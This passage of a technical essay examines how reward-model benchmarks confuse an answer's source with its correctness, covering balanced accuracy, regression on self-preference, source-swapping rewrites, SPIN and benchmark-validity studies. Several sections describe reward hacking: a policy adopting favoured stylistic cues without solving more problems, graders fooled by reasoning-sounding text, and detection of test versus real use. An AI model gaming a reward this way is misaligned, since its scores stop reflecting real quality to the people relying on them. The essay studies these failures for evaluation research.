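With the same $P$ and $Q$, judgment settles 50% of pairs, and the reward model guesses the usual winner in 90% of the rest. We can't determine from the two numbers in the data which order is right. As an example of this kind of problem, *ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, compares two models of a task in which people identify guns and tools under time pressure. One of the models assumes that deliberate processing dominates.

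A reward model may not consider correctness and source in any order, since it combines everything into one score. In a third version, correctness adds $b$ to the preferred answer's lead, and source adds or subtracts $h$. With the Bradley-Terry function $\sigma$, $P = \sigma(b+h)$ and $Q = \sigma(b-h)$, so $b = 1.57$ and $h = 1.37$.

These versions all fit the example perfectly, but they predict different results for equally difficult pairs in which both answers have the same writer:

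| Assumption | What the 95% and 55% would mean | Predicted accuracy with one writer |
|---|---|---|
| Source first | Source decides 40% of pairs | 92%, if judgment takes over |
| Judgment first | Judgment settles 50% of pairs | 75%, with random guesses on the rest |
| Both add to the score | Source counts for almost as much as correctness | 83% |

The last version is probably closest to how reward models work. Source-balanced accuracy is still useful because it needs none of these assumptions, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on pairs where the same writer wrote both answers.

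### When there are no conflicting pairs

If people wrote every right answer and a language model wrote every wrong one, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, $a$ is 1 and the reported accuracy equals $P$. Nobody has observed $Q$, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a reported score of 95% is compatible with any balanced accuracy from 47.5% to 97.5%. That score could come from a checker that ignored source and was right 95% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 95%, or from a detector that picked the human text 95% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

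Ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of $P$ very precise but give no information about $Q$. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same limit in another setting. When one language-model judge with one prompt marks a set of answers, the judge never varies, so its errors are mixed with differences between the answers and between the marking criteria, and no later calculation can separate them. Even so, researchers sometimes treat a reliability statistic calculated from these marks as a property of the judge.

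Only new pairs can settle the question. For the mathematics problems, that means finding wrong solutions written by people and correct ones written by the language model, or rewriting the existing solutions so that each is in the other writer's style.

### Why dividing one score by another doesn't work

Dividing a partial-input baseline's score by the full model's score can mislead about how much of the full model's score comes from that partial input. On EmoPrefer, the probe that used only source and length scored 65.8 and the trained audio-visual judge scored 66.8. The ratio is 98%, but this doesn't establish that 98% of the judge's score came from source and length.

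This calculation gives the wrong result for a perfect checker. On a benchmark with 90% alignment, the rule "choose the usual winner" scores 90% and the perfect checker scores 100%. Dividing the first score by the second gives 90%, even though the checker ignores source. The rule and the checker agree on 90% of the pairs because the usual winner's answer is better in those pairs. The decomposition gives the right result because the checker's $P$ and $Q$ are both 100%, so their difference is zero.

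The ratio can exceed 100%. On the video benchmark VBench-2.0, the generators' names alone predicted 78.2% of people's choices, while VideoReward predicted 50.6%. By this ratio, source would account for 155% of VideoReward's accuracy.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested what a high baseline implies about a full model in natural language inference. On the SNLI dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and one that also saw the context was right 91% of the time. Dividing 70 by 91 would suggest that more than three quarters of the full model's accuracy came from the hypothesis alone. They then took 300 examples that a simple baseline had got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, they moved a girl on an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. A model that ignored the context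 would have kept its old answer and been wrong, but the full model was right on about 73% of the edited examples.

It did much worse on edits that changed the correct label from "neutral" to "follows from the context", getting only 42% of them right. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later tested more tasks and datasets and found that full models may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

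### How many conflicting pairs are enough

High alignment leaves few of the most informative pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.4 points for $P$, estimated from 900 pairs, and about ±10 points for $Q$, estimated from 100. The margin is about ±5 points for the balanced accuracy of 75% and about ±4 for the 16 points from source. The reported accuracy has a margin of only about ±2 points because it hardly depends on $Q$.

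We would need about 600 conflicting pairs to reduce the margin on balanced accuracy to ±2 points, which means 6,000 pairs in total at 90% alignment. If the builder had split the original 1,000 pairs evenly between aligned and conflicting, the margin would have been ±2.4 points.

The margins matter most when comparing reward models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that language models score, gives the smallest difference a test can detect between two systems as 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of each score. With 100 conflicting pairs, two reward models would have to differ by about 7 points in balanced accuracy. Because both models judge the same pairs, directly comparing where they disagree may detect a smaller difference.

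The paper also warns that adding test items does not reduce some kinds of error. Here, a large benchmark with only two writers can show precisely how a reward model scores those writers' answers, but not how it would score a third writer's.

### Better writers, harder pairs and wrong labels

A gap between $P$ and $Q$ can also come from differences in difficulty. A strong writer usually loses to a weak one only on difficult questions, so conflicting pairs may be harder. Suppose a checker that ignores source is right on 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard ones. If 10% of aligned pairs and 80% of conflicting pairs are hard, $P$ is 92.5% and $Q$ is 75%. With 90% alignment, the formula would wrongly attribute 7 points to source.

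Random labeling mistakes have a similar effect because they are concentrated in the conflicting pairs, as they may have been in EmoPrefer. If one writer's answer is actually better in 90% of pairs and 5% of all labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 99% on the aligned pairs and 68% on the conflicting ones, and the formula would attribute 11 points to source.

For both reasons, the difference between reported and balanced accuracy can overstate the effect of source. It can also understate the effect if the usual winner's rare mistakes are easy to spot. Researchers can check the labels on conflicting pairs with extra care, and compare aligned and conflicting pairs of similar difficulty.

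### Regression with a term for source

Regression is another way to adjust for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used it to measure whether language-model judges overrate their own answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer too. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\text{judge's rating} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{human rating} + \gamma \times \text{own answer} + \text{error}$$

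The last variable is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over one that people rated equally good. The full version also has a term for answers from the judge's model family. In one of the paper's simulated examples, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each and the judge wrote one of them, it gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

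GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. The effects were small, about 0.02 for the two strongest models. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could change a ranking.

The regression includes human ratings to avoid counting real differences in quality as bias, but noise in those ratings leaves some of this problem in place. Suppose a judge's own answers are one point better and its ratings are fair. If noise in the human ratings lowers the estimated $\beta$ from 1 to 0.6, the regression attributes 0.6 of the point to quality and the remaining 0.4 to self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. They also assume that people and judges share other biases, such as a preference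 for long answers. When they added length to the regression, the results barely changed.

On a reward benchmark, the correctness label can replace the human rating in the regression. But if people wrote all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, "right" and "human" are the same variable, and neither the regression nor the formula can separate their effects.

### Swapping the source

We could also change the source and see whether the reward model's choice changes. This was easy with the EmoPrefer probe, which takes the writers' names as input. A reward model takes only text as input, so researchers have to rewrite the answers to change the source.

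*DynaCF* (2026) describes one such test. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, and leaves the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged. It then records how much the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one changes and whether the rejected answer now wins. This measures sensitivity to style in general, whereas a test of sensitivity to source would need a rewrite that imitates the other writer.

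Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduced the double rewriting described earlier, which cancels out the rewriter's own style, in *RATE*. They tested it on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. Across the whole experiment, double rewriting gave an effect near zero, while a single rewrite and a plain comparison of averages did not.

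Rewriting answers can create conflicting pairs even when alignment is 100%. In the example, perfectly swapping the styles of the two answers would turn aligned pairs into conflicting ones, and we would expect accuracy on them to fall from 95% to 55%. As with other rewriting tests, the reliability of the result depends on how well the rewrites imitate each style.

### Every writer on both sides

The most informative design has every writer produce both right and wrong answers to every question, and every reward model score them all. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers to the question about the shirt:

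| Writer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Language model | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The right answers score 0.9 points higher on average than the wrong ones, and the person's answers score 1.1 points higher than the language model's. The reward model scores the right answer higher when the same writer wrote both answers, or when the person wrote the right one. But it scores the person's wrong answer above the language model's right one. All the answers are to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain this error, although the person's mistake may be subtler than the language model's. RM-Bench uses a similar grid that varies style instead of writer.

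Each cell needs more than one answer, because the person's wrong answer may have scored well for reasons peculiar to it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about repeated scoring, and uses three runs because a single run can't show how much of the variation is noise.

With many writers and reward models, analysis of variance can divide the total variation in scores among them. The share for a factor such as the writer is

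$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

where $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations from the average. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used this method to study a different task. They asked language models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. Six models judged real conversations that the same six had taken part in, with about 50 conversations for each combination.

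| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the replies | 11.25% |
| Which model judged | 27.08% |
| Particular combinations of the two | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like real use. The writer therefore affected the judges in mostly the same way, and they showed little preference for conversations from their own model families.

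These percentages don't translate into points of accuracy. For example, the judge's share would not affect pairwise accuracy if judges differed only in how strict they were. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, distinguishes these differences in strictness from interactions that change the order of the answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that a judge's overall bias cancels when the same judges score every output. For a reward benchmark, the effects of the writer matter, both those shared by all reward models and those specific to one.

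The design also needs the same prompts for every writer. In EvalDetectBench, different people had used the six models, so the conversations also differed in subject. To check how much this mattered, the researchers cut each conversation to the user's first message and one reply. When the reply came from the original model, the writer explained 2.8% of the variance. When each judge wrote its own reply instead, the remaining differences between users' requests explained 1.0%, so most of the effect came from the replies.

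Even a perfect crossed design can't show whether the writer's share is an error. In EvalDetectBench's crossed experiment, the writer's share should have been zero because all the conversations came from real use. On a reward benchmark, one writer may simply write better answers. EvalDetectBench also tried to correct its scores for average differences between groups of conversations, but it removed only a tenth of each difference, partly because some groups were small. It did not consider removing more than half, because that would have required independent evidence that most of the difference was not real.

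## When favouring a source is sound judgment

A judge who can't check the answers does well to trust a writer who is usually right. Suppose a strong model gets 80% of questions right and a weak one 30%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the strong model is right on 56% of the questions (0.8 × 0.7), and only the weak model is right on 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If we build a benchmark from the questions that exactly one of them gets right, the strong model wrote the right answer in 56 of every 62 pairs, or about 90%.

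Even a judge who can check the answers may be right more often by trusting the source. Take the earlier checker, which was right in 80% of pairs, whoever wrote the answers. Its verdict gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the answer it prefers, while the source gives odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of the strong model's answer. When the checker prefers the weak model's answer, the strong model's answer is still right about 70% of the time. This judge would therefore be right most often by choosing the strong model's answer in every pair. Its choices would then match those of a detector with no knowledge of the subject.

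### The five premises if source is evidence

Someone who takes this view can accept the premises and conclusion of the source-detection argument but deny that they reveal a fault. On this view, labels follow source because some writers are better than others, so signs of who wrote an answer are useful to a reader who can't check it. A reward model that uses source to predict labels without judging the answers is like a person who chooses the weather forecaster with the better record without looking at a chart. Accuracy falls when both answers have the same writer, but any judge does worse after losing good evidence, so the fall doesn't show that using the source was improper.

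This defence requires the source to be about as reliable outside the benchmark as in it. RewardBench's mathematics pairs don't meet this requirement, because they include only problems that the fine-tuned GPT-4 got wrong. A reward model that always penalised the fine-tuned GPT-4's writing would do well on these pairs, but it would also mark down GPT-4's many correct solutions to other problems.

People may also prefer a writer's style for its own sake, and a benchmark of human preferences ought to count that. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models can learn this preference. A reward model that favours a long-winded writer may therefore be predicting people's choices correctly. But the survey adds that evaluators have widely adopted comparisons that control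 for length, so many of them evidently don't want to count everything that sways a reader. Where the label is supposed to mean that an answer is correct, readers' taste in style doesn't justify favouring a writer.

### Training on source deliberately

Some training methods use source as the label on purpose. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced one called SPIN. It starts with a set of prompts and example answers. The language model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the method treats the example as chosen and the model's answer as rejected. Nobody judges either one. Training then reduces a penalty much like the one in direct preference optimization (DPO):

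$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the example, $y'$ is the model's own answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives a text before and after the update. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. The penalty falls as the example becomes more probable and the model's own answer becomes less probable. In the next round, the updated model writes the rejected answers.

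Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the same examples in the ordinary way. Its average on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a chat test, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Continuing the ordinary training on those examples added less than one point to the six-test average. After two rounds, SPIN also did better than DPO training that used about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4.

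The gains shrank quickly, from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second, and then towards zero. This follows from the method, because training settles only when the model's answers are statistically the same as the examples and can no longer be told apart by source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples limits the model's performance. If 10% of the examples were wrong, a model that imitated them perfectly would also be wrong 10% of the time.

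The SPIN paper describes the examples as human, but OpenAI's models had generated the dialogues, so the experiment trained one model to write more like another. In the paper's illustration, the starting model answers a question about how commuters travel in Southampton with precise percentages, which it may have invented. The example answer begins with a disclaimer about having no current data, and after one round of training the model's answer does too. The training pair rewards both honesty and the use of a stock phrase, so the model may have learned either one.

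Other methods learn a separate reward model from examples. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) trains it together with the language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes this approach as a contest in which the reward model learns to tell expert answers from the language model's, while the language model learns to imitate the experts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) uses only expert examples and reports improvements on a public reward benchmark and on tests of the language model. These results could mean that expert examples teach a reward model what makes an answer good, or that the benchmark gives credit for recognising good writers.

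A developer who wants a model to copy a particular writer needs a reward model that detects the source. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. Its reward model is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, always with the teacher's answer as the preferred one, so the student gets a higher reward the more its answers resemble the teacher's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) develops the same idea.

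If the goal is better answers, the same design can go wrong. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that when the examples and the model's answers come from different writers, habits such as particular verbs or formats can dominate what the reward model learns. It proposes taking both the rejected and the chosen answers from one language model, with the rejected answers generated before fine-tuning on the examples and the chosen ones after. The two sets then differ mainly in what the fine-tuning taught, which can include the habits of the experts who wrote the examples as well as their skill.

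*Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards an answer for resembling human writing only if it passes an automatic correctness check. The machine answers used to train the human-or-machine detector have also passed this check, so the detector can't learn to identify machine answers by their errors. Recognising the source then affects how the model expresses a correct answer.

### A perfect source detector with no mathematics

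A detector that always correctly identifies who wrote a solution and which writer is stronger, but can't do simple arithmetic, would outscore the checker on the benchmark of strong and weak models described above. The table shows how often the solution chosen by each is correct when we keep the problems on which both solutions are right or both are wrong, again assuming independent mistakes.

| The two solutions | Random choice | Source detector | Checker |
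|---|---|---|---|
| One from each model | 55% | 80% | 74% |
| Both from the strong model | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Both from the weak model | 30% | 30% | 43% |

The detector wins only on the mixed pool. A developer who knew which model was stronger could get the same 80% there by using that model alone, without a reward model or a second solution. When one model wrote both solutions, the detector gives them equal scores, so the choice between them is random. Even with 16 solutions from the weak model, at least one of which would almost certainly be correct, the detector would still pick a correct one only 30% of the time.

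In best-of-N sampling, the candidates usually all come from the same model, so the rule "choose the human text" can't help choose between them. Treating source as evidence of correctness can therefore be justified on a benchmark and still fail in practice.

Real reward models respond to cues about who wrote an answer. These cues vary somewhat even among one model's answers, so a reward model would not score those answers equally. Favouring the samples that look most like the strong model's work would help if those samples also tend to be correct, but not if they only share its formatting.

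### When the language model can change its style

In reinforcement learning, the language model can also learn to produce the favoured cues. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points if a solution is correct and 3 points if it is terse and looks human. A language model that writes out every step and solves half its problems earns 1 point on average. It could raise its average to 4 by skipping steps, without solving any more problems. Learning to solve every problem in its old style would raise the average only to 2.

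Training also removes the correlation that justified the preference. Terse solutions may have been more likely to be correct when only careful people wrote them. Once the language model writes that way too, terseness no longer indicates whether a solution is right, but a fixed reward model keeps rewarding it. This is an example of reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stalls or falls.

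Documented cases involve surface features that aren't necessarily tied to a writer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Reward Under Attack*, a language model trained against step-by-step graders of mathematical reasoning got nearly perfect scores but less than 4% of the mathematics right. The graders gave high scores to text that sounded like careful reasoning. A language model could exploit a preference for one writer's style in the same way.

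### Replacing only the human solution

If source cues raise benchmark scores without helping in use, benchmarks with strong source cues should predict results poorly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reported this pattern. RewardBench's mathematics scores had almost no correlation with the performance of language models optimised against each reward model, while scores on RewardMATH, which replaced the human solutions with GPT-4 rewrites, correlated strongly with it.

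Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, then tested the possible causes separately in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, comparing 16 benchmark designs using 14 reward models. Some designs replaced only the human solution and kept RewardBench's single pairs and wrong solutions. The comparison with RewardMATH could not isolate that change. The last column below shows how often each reward model picked a correct solution from 64 written by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small mathematics model.

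| Reward model | Human against GPT-4 | GPT-4o rewrite against GPT-4 | GPT-4o rewrite against mixed models | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 87.8% | 67.5% | 37.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 68.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 56.2% |
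| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 52.8% |

OpenAssistant's reward model fell by 75 points when only the presentation of the correct solutions changed, and it scored at chance against wrong solutions from mixed models. This confirms that its high score on the original pairs had almost nothing to do with mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to a length bias, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. In best-of-64 selection, OpenAssistant's model was the worst of the 14 reward models. Internlm2-7b-reward, which had nearly the same score on the original pairs, picked correct solutions at a rate 20 points higher.

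ArmoRM's results are more mixed. Rewriting the human solutions lowered its score by 11 points, and drawing the wrong solutions from mixed models lowered it by another 20. The second drop could mean that ArmoRM had recognised GPT-4's writing in the wrong solutions, or that the new mistakes were harder for it to detect. They weren't harder for every reward model, since the Qwen model's score rose by 24 points after the same change.

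### Which designs predict results

To compare designs, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit each reward model missed as the number of samples grew to 1,024:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The curve $f$ shows the improvement with an ideal grader, and $g$ shows the improvement with the reward model. The horizontal position $x$ increases with the number of samples, up to a maximum $k$. $\gamma$ is 0 for a reward model that always chooses as well as the ideal grader and about 1 for one that gives no improvement. It was 0.99 for OpenAssistant and 0.42 for Skywork-o1.

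The next table gives $r^2$ separately for samples written by each of two language models. Here $r^2$ is the share of the variation in $\gamma$ among reward models that a benchmark's scores account for.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | One from mixed models | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
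| GPT-4o rewrite | One from mixed models | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from mixed models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from mixed models | Three from mixed models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

With 14 reward models, each figure is rough, but the main differences are large and appear for both language models. RewardBench's combination of human and GPT-4 solutions predicted almost nothing. When the wrong solutions came from a mix of models, rewriting the human solutions raised $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82 for the first language model. RewardMATH's format, which uses nine wrong solutions, predicted even better.

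Kim and colleagues advise benchmark builders to reduce differences other than correctness, make several comparisons per problem and draw answers from many models. Using one model for every answer holds the source fixed, but the design in which GPT-4o wrote both sides predicted results less well than the one that drew both sides from many models. A single model makes only certain kinds of mistake, and a reward model may have to judge others. The GPT-4o design also seems to have used artificial errors, which may have contributed to its weak results.

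They also caution against choosing a design only because it predicts $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for results after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, while another design exceeded 0.83. The PPO comparisons used ten reward models for one language model and nine for the other. Outside mathematics, they tested nine reward models with best-of-16 selection. Their mixed-model design predicted results on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did, but the evidence on safety was weaker.

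### Ranking writers and ranking answers

Frick and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, PPE, predicts what people think of a language model after training. Nine reward models each scored the same 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained copies and three unmodified models. Five of the nine copies were rated higher than the original Llama, and the other four were not clearly different from it.

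PPE also includes people's choices between answers by 20 language models, so Frick and colleagues could use the same data to test both ranking the models in the right order and choosing the preferred answer in individual pairs. Accuracy on pairs was the best predictor of the final ratings. Ranking the models correctly had almost no correlation with those ratings, as we would expect from the thought experiment, since one model had written all the training answers.

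Scores on the benchmark as a whole correlated at 0.77 with the final ratings, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. With nine reward models, the true correlation for the first benchmark could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. All nine were popular models with high RewardBench scores, which makes a weak or negative correlation on RewardBench more likely. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relation between accuracy and results, and warns that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different language models.

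One of PPE's results supports favouring a source. Accuracy on human preference pairs, usually written by two different models, predicted the ratings better than accuracy on correctness pairs, each written by one model. But the ratings came from people's votes, which gave the human preference test an obvious advantage. Adjusting the ratings for style reduced that advantage slightly, and the correctness pairs predicted the ratings as well as before.

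### The best reward model for selection can be poor for training

RewardBench 2 takes most of its answers from many models, but its scores predict well how reward models perform when choosing among one model's answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their results on these tests was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which probably raised that figure, but the result still shows that a benchmark can be useful without taking all its answers from one model.

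Training gave different results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tülu, with Tülu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tülu, with only Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 57.0–58.5 |
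| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tülu, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers. When used for training, they did worse than every Tülu-based model except those with reversed labels. Among the first nine, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the result.

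Malik and colleagues attribute the poor training results to differences between the reward model and the language model it trains, either in their base models or in their training prompts. Favouring a source may be part of the cause, since reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model, and a Llama-based one might push Tülu to answer more like Llama without improving its answers. The reward model might equally be less accurate on the new kinds of answer Tülu produces as it changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.
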